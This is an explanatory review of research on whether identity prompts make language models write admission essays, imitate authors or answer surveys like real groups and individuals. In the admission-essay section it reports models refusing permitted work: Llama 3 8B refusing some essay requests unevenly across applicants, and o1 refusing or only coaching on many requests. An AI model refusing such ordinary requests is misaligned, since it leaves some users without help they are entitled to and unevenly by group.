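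How alike two essays with a similarity of 0.88 are depends on the embedding model, so the score doesn't mean that they are 88% alike. Many models place all texts in roughly the same direction. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that random pairs of texts had an average cosine of 0.996 with GPT-2 embeddings, 0.549 with BERT-base and 0.016 with all-mpnet-base, a model built for comparing sentences. A similarity of 0.88 would be unusually low with GPT-2, while with all-mpnet-base it would mean that two texts were close to paraphrases.

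*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) deals with the same problem by subtracting a baseline, the average similarity of randomly chosen words. For the admission essays, a natural baseline is the similarity between human essays. Relative to that, the similarity between generated and human essays is about 0.03 lower, and the similarity between the two kinds of generated essay is about 0.07 higher. Even these differences depend on the embedding model. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed mathematically that the cosine can be arbitrary for some simple models, and they warn against relying on it blindly. However, TF-IDF, which uses no embeddings, led to the same conclusion about how easy the generated essays are to spot.

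A rough calculation shows why a gap of 0.03 in average cosine can allow near-perfect classification. If every essay's vector is scaled to length 1, the average squared distance between two essays is 2 × (1 − their average cosine). For a human and a generated essay, with an average cosine of 0.855, that is 0.29. Part of this distance comes from variation within each set. The human essays contribute 1 − 0.885 = 0.115. If generated essays resemble one another about as closely as default and prompted ones do, they contribute 1 − 0.955 = 0.045. The remaining 0.13 is the squared distance between the centers of the two sets.

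The centers are therefore about 0.36 apart (the square root of 0.13), while a typical human essay is about 0.34 from the human center. Human essays vary in hundreds of directions, but the shift from human to generated writing is the same for every essay, so a classifier only has to learn that one direction to tell them apart.

This also suggests why the demographic prompts did so little. If nearly all generated essays differ from nearly all real ones in the same way, then most of the difference between a model's essay and those of Black applicants, for example, is also found between the model's essay and those of applicants in general. Telling the model that the applicant is Black doesn't address that shared difference, so a prompt could get every demographic difference right and still produce an obviously machine-written essay.

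### Words borrowed from the prompt

Real applicants used words such as "year", "time", "friend" and "would" more than the models did. These words help tell a story about particular people over time. The models favored abstract words from the essay questions, such as "challenge" and "growth". For example, one of the Common Application's questions asks about an event that "sparked a period of personal growth", and a model is apt to mention growth repeatedly in its essay.

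The models treated demographic details in much the same way. Lee and colleagues found that words such as "parent" and "Asian" were more common in the prompted essays than in real essays by the same groups. An applicant whose parents never went to college may write about working in the family shop or translating a letter from the bank without ever mentioning their education. The prompt includes her parents' level of education but not the shop or the letter, so the model writes about their education.

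*AI constructs gendered struggle narratives* (Fitzsimons, Gerber and Long, 2025) quotes an essay by an OpenAI model in which the narrator recalls "Navigating the hallways as [my transitioned self]" and coming to understand the power of self-acceptance. The bracketed phrase adds the applicant's gender identity to a sentence that would otherwise suit almost anyone.

Meta's Llama 3 8B occasionally refused Lee and colleagues' requests for an essay, and the refusals weren't spread evenly across applicants. Similarity scores can't measure this effect because there is no essay to score. If a model refuses many requests for one group and few for another, comparisons between them become harder because the remaining essays no longer represent both groups equally well. How an applicant describes herself may also determine whether she gets any help.

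Fitzsimons and colleagues found that the wording of a request can also affect whether a model writes the essay. They asked GPT-4o and o1, a later OpenAI model, for 80 essays each. GPT-4o wrote all 80, but o1 wrote only 58 and otherwise refused or offered coaching, such as an outline for the student to fill in. It was more likely to refuse or coach when the request was in the first person ("I am applying to college this year") than when it asked for an essay that a high-school student could use. Lee and colleagues' demographic prompts were in the first person, as an applicant's own request would be.

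### Tiny gains and losses by group

Because an overall average could hide a group for whom the prompts worked well, Lee and colleagues checked whether the prompts brought the generated essays closer to real essays by particular groups. Similarity rose slightly for first-generation and Black applicants and fell slightly for White, Asian and Latino applicants. Prompting by sex or location reproduced a group's writing no better.

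Some of these differences were statistically significant, but a significant difference can still be small. A t-test divides a difference by its standard error, the typical amount by which chance would make it vary from sample to sample. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. In an invented example, a prompt raises similarity by 0.0005 on average, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.03. With 100 essays, the standard error is 0.003 and t is about 0.17, far below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. With 200,000 essays, the standard error is 0.00007 and t is about 7.5, far above the threshold. In both cases the average change is 0.0005, which no reader would notice.

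The real tests were about that big. They had 204,622 degrees of freedom, a figure that reflects the number of observations. It equals 7 × 29,232 − 2, so each applicant seems to have counted once for each of seven models. (The eighth may be missing because of Llama 3 8B's refusals.)

For Black applicants, t was 2.327 and p was 0.020, so a difference at least this large would appear about 2% of the time if there were no real effect. With so many observations, this t corresponds to a correlation of about 0.005, well below the 0.1 that is commonly considered small. It accounts for roughly 0.003% of the variation in the scores.

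The 2% p-value is probably too low. The test assumes independent observations, but the seven scores for each applicant share the same person, question and real essay. If those scores were perfectly correlated, there would effectively be only 29,232 observations, and t would shrink by a factor of √7, to 0.88. A correlation of just 0.07 among an applicant's scores would be enough to bring t below 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. The researchers also tested several groups, which made a p-value this low more likely to occur by chance in at least one of them.

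The best reading is that the prompt had no practical effect for Black applicants. However, Thacker (2026), in *Telling ChatGPT Your Identity Won't Make Essays Sound Like You*, a post on an essay-review company's website, concludes that identity prompts "actively backfired" for them. The post gives the same t and p but describes a decrease in similarity, whereas Lee and colleagues report an increase. Thacker's advice that demographic labels are a poor substitute for specific details fits the study well enough. But the evidence that a prompt reduced similarity comes from the White, Asian and Latino results, and those decreases were tiny too.

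### Other schools and newer models

Applicants to one selective engineering school are not representative of American teenagers. Their essays probably mention robotics clubs more often than most, and a model's default essay might suit applicants elsewhere better. The models also date from 2024.

*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared essays from three American institutions with essays by GPT-5-mini, a more recent OpenAI model. The researchers also used a different kind of measure, grouping similar sentences from all the essays into clusters of recurring ideas instead of reducing each essay to one average. An essay scored high if its sentences were far from the crowded clusters or fell between clusters. The researchers repeatedly drew 120 human and 120 generated essays and scored them together.

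The human essays scored higher by about one standard deviation (0.991) on average. They scored higher in all eight combinations of institution and essay question, by 0.42 to 1.66 standard deviations. So neither the engineering school nor the age of the models can explain why people's essays cover more ground than generated ones.

Moon and colleagues compared each human essay with generated essays alone to measure how far it was from the model's usual ideas. Essays that were farther away tended to get higher creativity ratings, with each standard deviation of distance associated with an increase of about a third of a standard deviation. The applicants who wrote them also had slightly better SAT scores and college grades, with coefficients of 0.10 and 0.05. These relationships are weak, but they suggest that some of what models leave out is worth keeping.

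In the pooled samples, creativity ratings rose strongly with the breadth score among human essays (0.67) but hardly at all among generated ones (0.05). A generated essay can therefore look creative by itself while repeating ideas from many other generated essays, and an applicant who reads only her own draft can't see the repetition.

Moon and colleagues found that a newer model's default essays still lack the variety of human ones. They used no demographic prompts, so their study updates only half of Lee and colleagues' result. A newer model might make better use of an applicant's background, but testing that would require a new version of the paired experiment.

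### A fuller prompt and a second draft

Lee and colleagues tested one short demographic prompt, and its failure doesn't show that every prompt would fail. A model might do better if it were given samples of the applicant's own writing, or if it were told to avoid abstract language and mention her race only when the story needs it. Those instructions would address the general difference between model and human writing, which seems to be most of the problem.

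A longer prompt full of memories would also change what is being tested. If the applicant describes the family shop, the customer who never paid and what her father said about him, the essay may well sound more like her. But the resemblance would come from the details she supplied, so the experiment would provide little evidence about whether the model can reproduce how first-generation students write.

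Applicants can also ask for changes to the first draft, rewrite paragraphs, or start with their own text and use a model only to edit it. This could restore some of what the first draft lacks. In another part of their study, Moon and colleagues asked people for unusual uses for a fork. People working alone came up with a wider range of uses than people working with GPT-4, but the difference was only 0.385 standard deviations. In similar tasks about bricks and knives, the differences between people and a model working alone were 1.23 and 1.38. The tasks used different objects and models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that human involvement preserves some variety.

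Starting from a human draft doesn't guarantee that the writer's voice survives, though. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models edited human-written essays in response to expert feedback. The edits moved the essays in the same direction whichever model made them. The edited essays were less varied than the originals and fell in a region of the embedding space that had contained no human essays. An applicant who asks a model to polish her draft may therefore have the same problem as one who asks for an essay from scratch. The effect probably depends heavily on whether she lets the model rewrite whole paragraphs or only takes its advice.

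### Stories that an average can hide

Averaging the embeddings is a more serious limitation for the claim that demographic prompts change little. Two essays can have almost the same average vector because they use similar language, yet tell very different stories. For example, one might describe a girl learning to love mathematics, and another might describe her learning to love it despite a teacher who thinks girls can't do it. An admissions officer would notice the difference, but the essays could still have a cosine similarity of 0.95.

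Fitzsimons and colleagues looked for such differences by having three undergraduates code the 138 usable essays without knowing which prompt had produced each one. The prompts varied the applicant's stated gender, the essay question, whether the request was in the first person, and whether it listed interests such as dance and the trombone.

The themes of the generated essays varied with the gender given in the prompt. Of the 16 essays for transgender male applicants, 15 were about overcoming how society views or treats the narrator, as were 13 of the 14 for transgender female applicants. This theme was rare when the prompt gave no gender, somewhat more common for male applicants, and more common still for female applicants. Nine of the ten essays for genderqueer applicants described the narrator contributing to a community as one of its members, which was less common when the prompt gave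 no gender or described the applicant as male or female.

The researchers tested 18 features of the essays against five features of the prompts, or 90 combinations, so a few of their significant results could be due to chance. The result about society's treatment is unlikely to be, because its p-value was about 3 in a billion, far below the threshold of about 0.0006 set by the usual correction for 90 tests. The result about communities, with a p-value of 0.0019, doesn't meet that threshold.

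So demographic prompts can have a far larger effect than the similarity scores suggest. A single word about gender may determine the central conflict of an applicant's life in a generated essay. That doesn't make the essays more faithful, and Fitzsimons and colleagues had no essays by real transgender applicants for comparison. Some of those applicants surely write about prejudice, but it is harder to believe that 28 out of 30 would when the question asks only about personal growth or a belief they once challenged. Some would rather write about other subjects, such as music.

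Lee and colleagues' averages could also hide subtler traces of an author's background, such as the writing habits of people who went to private schools. A classifier trained to predict background from real essays may detect these traces. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) applies such classifiers to generated admission essays.

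## Other tests of whose writing a model resembles

*Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* trained its background classifiers on essays by 59,723 applicants to the University of California, all written before ChatGPT was released.

The researchers first ran the essays through LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that counts words in dozens of categories, such as articles, pronouns and long words. From these counts, one classifier learned to guess whether an applicant had a parent with a college degree, another whether the applicant went to a private school, and another whether the applicant's grades were below the median. The classifiers then labeled essays that four models had written in answer to the same questions, with no personal details in the prompt:

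| | College-educated parent | Private school | Below-median grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real applicants (actual share) | 51% | 14% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 90% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 61% | 93% |
| Mistral Small | 74% | 84% | 61% |

The models seem to write like privileged applicants, though not like ones with good grades. But the top row shows applicants' actual characteristics, while the other rows show a fallible classifier's guesses based on the models' essays. For a fair comparison, we would also need the classifier's guesses based on real applicants' essays.

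This matters most for schools. The school classifier labeled only 63.2% of human essays correctly, while labeling every essay "public" would have been correct for about 86%. If the 63.2% applies to the ordinary mix of applicants, the classifier mislabeled about 37% of real essays. Private-school applicants wrote only 14% of them, so at least 23% of all essays must have been public-school essays labeled "private". In total, the classifier would have labeled between 23% and 51% of real essays "private". Claude 3 Haiku's 61% is much less striking next to 51% than next to 14%, although GPT-3.5's 95% is still far above the range.

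The result for parents' education is sounder. The two groups are nearly equal in size, and the classifier was right 70.5% of the time. So if its mistakes were evenly spread, it would have labeled about half of real essays "college-educated".

The grades are harder to interpret. Together, the classifiers' labels for Claude 3 Haiku's writing match a graduate's child, probably at a private school, with below-median grades. Some applicants fit that description, but it's at least as likely that the model's writing doesn't resemble that of anyone in the data and that each classifier responded to a different quirk.

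### Choosing a group for text that fits none

In Lee and colleagues' embedding comparison, the generated essays weren't close to any group's essays. This is compatible with the classifier result, because a classifier with two labels has to assign one of them even to a text unlike any it has seen.

Suppose two style features describe every essay. Essays by children of graduates center on (6, 5) and essays by first-generation applicants on (4, 5), with most essays within 3 units of their group's center. The groups differ only on the first feature, so a classifier learns to use only that one. It might compute s = x − 5, where x is the first feature, and convert s into a probability with the logistic formula.

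A model writes an essay at (9, 15). Its s is 4, so the classifier gives a 98% probability that the author's parents went to college. But the essay is 10.4 units from that group's center and 11.2 from the other's, while the two centers are only 2 units apart, so by distance it belongs to neither group. The classifier would give the same 98% to an essay at (9, 5), which a graduate's child could well have written.

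In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) found this pattern in real text. He had an open model, Qwen 3 32B, imitate 50 bloggers and measured how similar the posts were with LUAR, a model trained on Reddit posts to give texts by the same person a high similarity. Sets of posts by the same blogger averaged 0.756, and sets by different bloggers averaged 0.626. With the best imitation method, the similarity between the generated posts and the target blogger's posts was only 0.508, lower than the average between different bloggers.

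They were still more similar on average to the intended blogger (0.497) than to a wrong one (0.459), and the intended blogger came out ahead in about 63% of comparisons. A test that only measured which blogger was closer would have found some success at imitation but missed that no blogger was close.

### Counting style features

Earlier work compared admission essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with real ones, one LIWC count at a time, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If long words make up at most a fifth of the text in 70% of real essays but in only 10% of generated ones, the gap at that point is 0.6. This statistic can detect a difference in spread, which a comparison of averages cannot.

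The generated essays used longer words than human-written essays and varied less from one another on many features. On the features that best separated groups of applicants, the models' distributions were closest to those of men, applicants with college-educated parents, and people from areas with more friendships across social classes. The result for gender often reversed when the analysis covered only public-university applicants or combined many features, so the evidence that models write like men is weaker than the evidence that they write like applicants with college-educated parents.

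Classifiers are more informative when researchers know who wrote the original text, because the change in a classifier's guess then measures what a language model did to the writing. *Secret Keepers* (2024) compared trait guesses for people's own texts with guesses for versions that language models had produced from them. With the models' versions, classifiers guessed that writers were older than they were, and mistook non-Democrats for Democrats more often than the reverse.

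### A writing sample or a label

A demographic label may give a model too little information about how a group writes, and an obvious remedy is to show the model some of the group's writing. Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both labels and writing samples in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*. They collected 3,677 Reddit posts and 1,094 YouTube captions from communities of lower and higher socioeconomic status. They then gave GPT-5, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Mistral Small 3.2 the first 25 words of each text and compared the models' continuations with the real ones on 94 features of style.

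One prompt only asked for a continuation, another also asked the model to keep the style of the opening, and a third added that the writer was of lower or upper socioeconomic status. Asking for the same style made little difference. The label made the models' texts for the two groups differ more, but often by too much or in the wrong direction. For example, people in the higher-status communities used longer words on average, and all four models exaggerated this gap when given the label. They also wrote shorter posts, but Mistral and Qwen wrote longer ones for the higher-status group than for the lower-status group.

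The real differences were small, so they are easy to exaggerate. By one standard formula, the Reddit posts had a grade 7.04 reading level in the lower-status communities and 7.18 in the higher-status ones. The researchers inferred status from the community, using forums about poverty and frugality for one group and pastimes such as golf and sailing for the other. People may write differently about paying a bill than about a golf trip, whatever they earn.

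Twenty-five words is a very short sample, but Gemma's style changed little when Bassignana and colleagues gave it openings of up to 80 words. The small improvement favored the higher-status writers.

### Imitating one person from a few samples

An applicant can give a model more than 80 words, and she wants it to sound like her rather than like a group. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six models five texts by an ordinary writer and a summary of another of that writer's texts, then asked for a new version of the summarized text in the writer's style. They did this for 400 writers, and for four of the models they also ran a control with the summary but no samples.

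To score the results, they trained attribution programs on each writer's real texts and checked whether the right name was among a program's top five guesses. These are the figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators:

| | Summary only | With five samples | Writer's real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| Emails | 29% | 60% | 80% |
| Blogs | 20% | 44% | 96% |
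| Online forums | 19% | 36% | 90% |

The model scored 92% on news with writing samples and 88% without them, so the high score is weak evidence of imitation. Journalists tend to cover their own subjects, and the summary alone is enough to identify many of them. In the other genres the samples helped a good deal, and far more than demographic labels helped with admission essays. But an admission essay is probably more like a personal blog than a news report, and on blogs the model still scored far below the real writers.

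The blog posts also mostly failed to pass as human. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, classified 19% of Gemini's posts as human when the model was given samples and under 1% when it wasn't. For GPT-4o the figure was below 1% either way, though the detector may be better at recognizing OpenAI's models.

Supplying more samples helps little. Wang and colleagues found little difference between two samples and ten, and *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026), which tried up to twenty excerpts per author, got its best results from prompting with five. Choosing samples on the same subject as the new text made attribution worse, perhaps because those samples showed less of the writer's range.

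Newer models have the same trouble. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, asked six of them to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. Each prompt contained three reviews of about 700 words and asked for a review of a different kind of product. An imitation counted as successful if its LUAR distance from the samples was below 0.265, the value that best separated pairs of reviews by the same person from pairs by different people. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked reviewers whose own reviews all met this standard.

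GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded in 400 attempts each. Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 32.5%, but largely by copying. With the simpler prompt, 743 of its sentences exactly matched sentences in the samples. The same comparison between two sets of each reviewer's own texts found 58 matches across all 100 reviewers. A longer prompt that described how to imitate style and forbade copying reduced Gemini's matches only to 690.

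If a model repeats sentences from an applicant's old essay, that doesn't show it can write a new one in her voice, though she might not mind the repetition.

Sawant tried describing a writer's style to a model instead of only showing it examples. A model read up to ten of a blogger's posts, wrote a profile of the style, and then generated text from that profile. When another model checked the generated text against a list of the blogger's traits, it matched 54% of them, compared with 43% for the blogger's own posts. Measured with LUAR, the generated text had no such advantage. Sawant explains that the profile and the checklist are both made by having a language model list the features it identifies as salient in someone's writing. Text can match that list and still lack what makes the person recognizable.

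### Training a model on one author

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen texts, can do much better than putting samples in a prompt. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the two methods for imitating 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The models competed against 28 writers from leading American graduate programs in creative writing, who imitated the same authors in excerpts of up to 450 words.

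For the prompting test, the writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions, with 20 excerpts by the author they were to imitate, a description of that author's style and an outline of what to write. For the fine-tuning test, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. They used GPT-4o to describe what happened in each passage, then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn such descriptions back into that author's prose. The training data left out the passages that the human writers had imitated.

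Readers saw one human and one generated excerpt without knowing which was which. To judge style, they also saw the author's original and chose the excerpt that imitated it more closely. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online.

The paper reports odds ratios. For experts judging style, the ratio was 0.16 with prompting and 8.16 after fine-tuning, where anything above 1 favors the AI. An odds ratio of 8.16 doesn't mean that experts chose the AI eight times as often. It divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI with probability p, this is (p / (1 − p))², so p is about 0.74. Converting the other ratios in the same way gives the approximate share of choices that went to the AI:

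| | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closer style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, better writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better writing | 57% | 70% |

The experts' preference reversed after fine-tuning. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-generated, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues trace part of the experts' earlier dislike to clichés, which fine-tuning reduced. The two sets aren't fully comparable, since the fine-tuned one covered fewer authors and a single model, but that alone is unlikely to explain a change this large.

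This is the best evidence that the failures of prompting aren't a fixed limit on what language models can write. GPT-4o is also older than the models that failed to imitate Amazon reviewers. However, the fine-tuned models were compared only with other imitators, so the experiment doesn't show that readers would mistake the models' prose for the author's own.

A student can't easily copy the method, either. Fine-tuning cost a median of only $81 per author, including the generated text, and results didn't depend on how much an author had written. But even the lowest bill for an author implies nearly 0.9 million tokens of training, or about a thousand admission essays of the maximum length. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) tries to reduce the text needed by predicting changes to a model's weights or internal activations from three sample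 abstracts by a scientist. In all six methods it compared, closer imitation of style came with some loss of text quality.

Even a perfect imitation might not satisfy the people who read admission essays. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes interviews with the expert readers after they learned they had preferred AI writing. Many of them responded that the value of writing lies in the process and the writer's intention rather than in the finished text. Admissions staff have a more practical reason to care about the process, because they use the essay to learn about the person who wrote it.

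### Which failures each test can detect

A model can resemble the wrong group, write with too little variety, or miss an individual's voice, and few tests are sensitive to all of these:

| Test | Wrong group | Too little variety | Wrong individual voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background classifier | Yes, if the text resembles one of its groups | No | No |
| Distributions of style counts | Yes | Yes | No |
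| Authorship attribution | No | No | Yes, if subject matter doesn't give the writer away |
| Authorship similarity with human baselines | Only with group data | Yes, if it compares generated texts with each other | Yes |
| Readers choosing between two imitations | No | No | Only relative to the other imitation |

A lack of variety is easy to overlook because a single text cannot reveal it. Sawant's generated posts had an average LUAR similarity of 0.858 to one another even when they imitated different bloggers, well above the 0.756 between sets of posts by one real blogger. Each fine-tuned model in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study contributed only one excerpt, so readers could not have noticed if a model imitating Han Kang could write only variations on one very good paragraph.

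## Simulated survey answers compared with real ones

Demographic prompts have worked best on opinion surveys. A survey question offers a fixed set of answers, and pollsters record how each group chose among them. Researchers can therefore compare a simulated group's answers with the real group's without first deciding what makes two pieces of writing alike.

### Backstories taken from real people

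*When Synthetic Users Fail* traces the optimistic side of this research to Argyle, Busby and colleagues, who published *Out of One, Many* in 2023. They argued that a language model trained on text by many kinds of people has many biases rather than one, and that a suitable introduction in the prompt can bring out those of a particular group. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how accurately a model reproduces the relationships between ideas, attitudes and circumstances in real groups.

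"Out of One, Many" proposed four tests of algorithmic fidelity, which is how closely a model reproduces the patterns of attitudes found in human groups. Readers shouldn't be able to tell the model's answers from people's, but they should be able to infer a simulated person's background from the answers. The answers should also follow naturally from that background, and the relationships among answers, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data.

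The researchers turned each survey participant's recorded details into a short first-person backstory. GPT-3, a base model from 2020, then continued the text. Taking backstories from a representative survey also corrects the mix of people:

P(vote) = Σ P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory)

Suppose the model predicts that a candidate will win 30% of young voters and 60% of older ones. If young people wrote 80% of its training text, its estimate without backstories might be 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36%. If young people make up 40% of the electorate, backstories in the right proportions give 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 60% = 48%. This correction doesn't fix errors in the 30% and 60% predictions themselves.

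For the main test, the researchers used the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. The backstories covered race, sex, age, ideology, party, church attendance and interest in politics, among other things, and GPT-3 completed a sentence about whom the person had voted for. These are the Republican candidate's shares:

| Election | Real respondents | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
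| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it can't have contained the 2020 result. The simulated and real votes were also strongly related person by person, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. (These are tetrachoric correlations, which treat each yes-or-no answer as a cut through an underlying scale.)

This is evidence of fidelity, but the backstories made the task easier by including party and ideology. Most American partisans vote for their own party, so a rule based on party alone would also do well. The match was poor only for pure independents, who have no party on which to base a prediction. Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists also expect these voters to be especially hard to predict.

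Their other tests are harder to explain away like this. In one, GPT-3 and real people each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They correctly guessed the supposed writer's party for 52.2% of GPT-3's lists and 59.5% of the human lists, compared with 33% by chance.

In another test, GPT-3 received a person's answers to eleven survey questions and predicted the twelfth. The researchers used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, to compare how strongly the answers were associated in the real and simulated data. The mean difference was only 0.026. But Cramér's V has no sign, so it can't show whether a simulated relationship runs in the wrong direction.

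### Early tests with less flattering results

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the OpinionQA dataset, built from 1,498 Pew survey questions, and used earth mover's distance to compare nine models' answers with those of 60 American groups. When prompted without a persona, every model gave answers further from those of the population as a whole than any of the 60 groups did.

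They then steered the models toward 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. Each prompt identified the group through an answer to an earlier survey question, a free-text self-description, or an instruction to pretend to be a member. They scored each question with whichever prompt worked best, which was generous because a user without the real answers wouldn't know which one to pick. Most models still improved only modestly, and by about the same amount for every group, so the groups represented worst before steering were still represented less well than the others.

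The newest OpenAI model in the study, text-davinci-003, typically gave one answer a probability above 99%. It matched the most common view among liberals fairly well but left out the liberals who disagreed. For example, it showed almost unanimous approval of Joe Biden.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 the profiles of 7,530 ANES respondents and asked it to rate feelings toward various groups from 0 to 100. Every average rating was within one standard deviation of the human average, but this is a loose standard because people's ratings vary so much. In regressions relating the ratings to age, race, party and other characteristics, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data. Of the coefficients that differed, 32% had the wrong sign, which is about 15% of all coefficients.

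Much of the accuracy came from the political details in the prompts. Prompts that gave only a person's politics were about as accurate as those that gave the full profile. Prompts that gave only demographics produced much larger errors in ratings of politically charged groups, such as the parties, Muslims, and gays and lesbians.

Argyle and colleagues had suggested using simulated answers to try out questions and plan studies before paying for human respondents. But Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated data can mislead planners too. The data exaggerated partisan hostility and varied too little, so a researcher relying on them would conclude that 33 partisans were enough to detect a rise in hostility since 2012. Based on the human data, the researcher would need nearly ten times as many. The same prompt also produced less extreme answers in July 2023 than in April, because OpenAI had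 updated the model in between.

### Survey simulation in 2026

Those models are now several generations old, but the newer evidence is also mixed. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports Pew's tests of "digital twins", simulated respondents that each stand in for a real person. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. The simulated respondents also made some answers look nearly universal, much as text-davinci-003 had.

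Accuracy seems to depend heavily on whether pollsters have asked the question before. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tested popular industry methods. One simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval and within 1.8 points on voters' preferred party for Congress, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. More data and bigger models didn't help.

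Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* used questions that pollsters and market researchers submitted in December 2025. The simulated answers failed to match those of 2,000 American adults on both political and non-political subjects. Verasight, which produced both reports, sells surveys of real people and so has a reason to be sceptical of simulated ones, but Pew's results are similar.

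*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures how many real respondents a simulation can replace. An estimate worth ten respondents is about as accurate as a poll of ten people. The researchers tested recent GPT, Claude and open models in November 2026, using 3,041 older survey items as well as new polls. For three models, the raw answer probabilities were worth 1.8, 3.9 and 1.3 respondents. Assuming that every answer is equally popular was worth 4.4.

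The raw probabilities were overconfident and too low for answers such as "don't know", so the researchers corrected them with a two-parameter adjustment. They also put some real answers in the prompt, which made the simulation 1.2 to 2.1 times as valuable on one-off poll questions. The best case for simulation today is probably as a supplement to a small human survey, which keeps the model's estimates near the truth.

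Another approach, *Anthology* prompting, replaces the list of attributes with a long life story. It comes from *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024). In *Anamnesis*, Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026) built a public tool around this method and used it to repeat parts of Pew surveys on politics and biomedical issues. The resulting distributions were closer to the real ones than those from standard persona prompts. This suggests that a fuller description can help, but the tool's developers ran the test themselves, and standard persona prompts are a weak baseline.

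Some objections to simulation don't depend on its accuracy. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center Is – and Is Not – Using AI in Our Work*, says that Pew doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion. Pew accepts that the imitations may improve but holds that the point of polling is to ask real people. Bisbee and colleagues add that a model trained on old text may reproduce past opinions, which matters when a survey is meant to detect change. A company choosing between two slogans can reasonably care less about these objections than a pollster who tells a government what its citizens want.

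### Unusual people and unusual prompts

People often hold opinions that are rare in their own group. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) reports that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. The paper calls a persona "incongruous" if one of its traits makes another less likely, such as a liberal who wants more military spending.

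They asked seven models to write statements from the point of view of such personas and of more typical ones. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the opinion named in the prompt. Its labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,200 statements. The average success rates were:

| Topic | Typical persona | Incongruous persona |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% |
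| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The average gap is 9.7 percentage points. Although the prompts stated the opinion outright, the models sometimes gave the opinion stereotypical of the group instead. GPT-3.5 followed the prompts best overall, but its statements for each persona were the least varied.

These models date from 2023, and newer ones may make this mistake less often. It is still worrying for applicants. If an applicant is the daughter of farm workers and loves golf, a model may write an essay more typical of a farm worker's daughter, even when she has mentioned golf.

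The format of the prompt matters too. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, asked five open models to write self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 combinations of race or ethnicity and gender. They either told the model who it was, asked it to think of such a person, or gave the details as answers in an interview. They also varied how they indicated the group, using a plain description ("a Hispanic woman"), labelled categories, or a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia".

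To look for stereotypes, the researchers counted words that were significantly more common for a group than for White or male personas. Self-descriptions for Black personas often mentioned "resilience", and those for Middle Eastern personas mentioned "faith". Names and the interview format reduced the number of such words in all five models. When asked to think of a Hispanic person, one model wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English, but it wrote none that way in the interview format.

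Simulated answers with fewer stereotypes aren't necessarily closer to real ones, because a surname may give the model less demographic information. Lutz and colleagues found that models sometimes assumed surnames common among Black Americans belonged to people in France.

Their survey test compares simulated answers with real ones for eight of the groups, using 100 questions from OpinionQA. In the best model, OLMo-2-7B, the interview format lowered the average earth mover's distance between the two from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt named the group. When the prompt used a surname instead, the distance stayed at about 0.14. So there is some evidence that the interview format brings simulated answers closer to real ones, while the evidence for using names is mainly that they reduce stereotyping.

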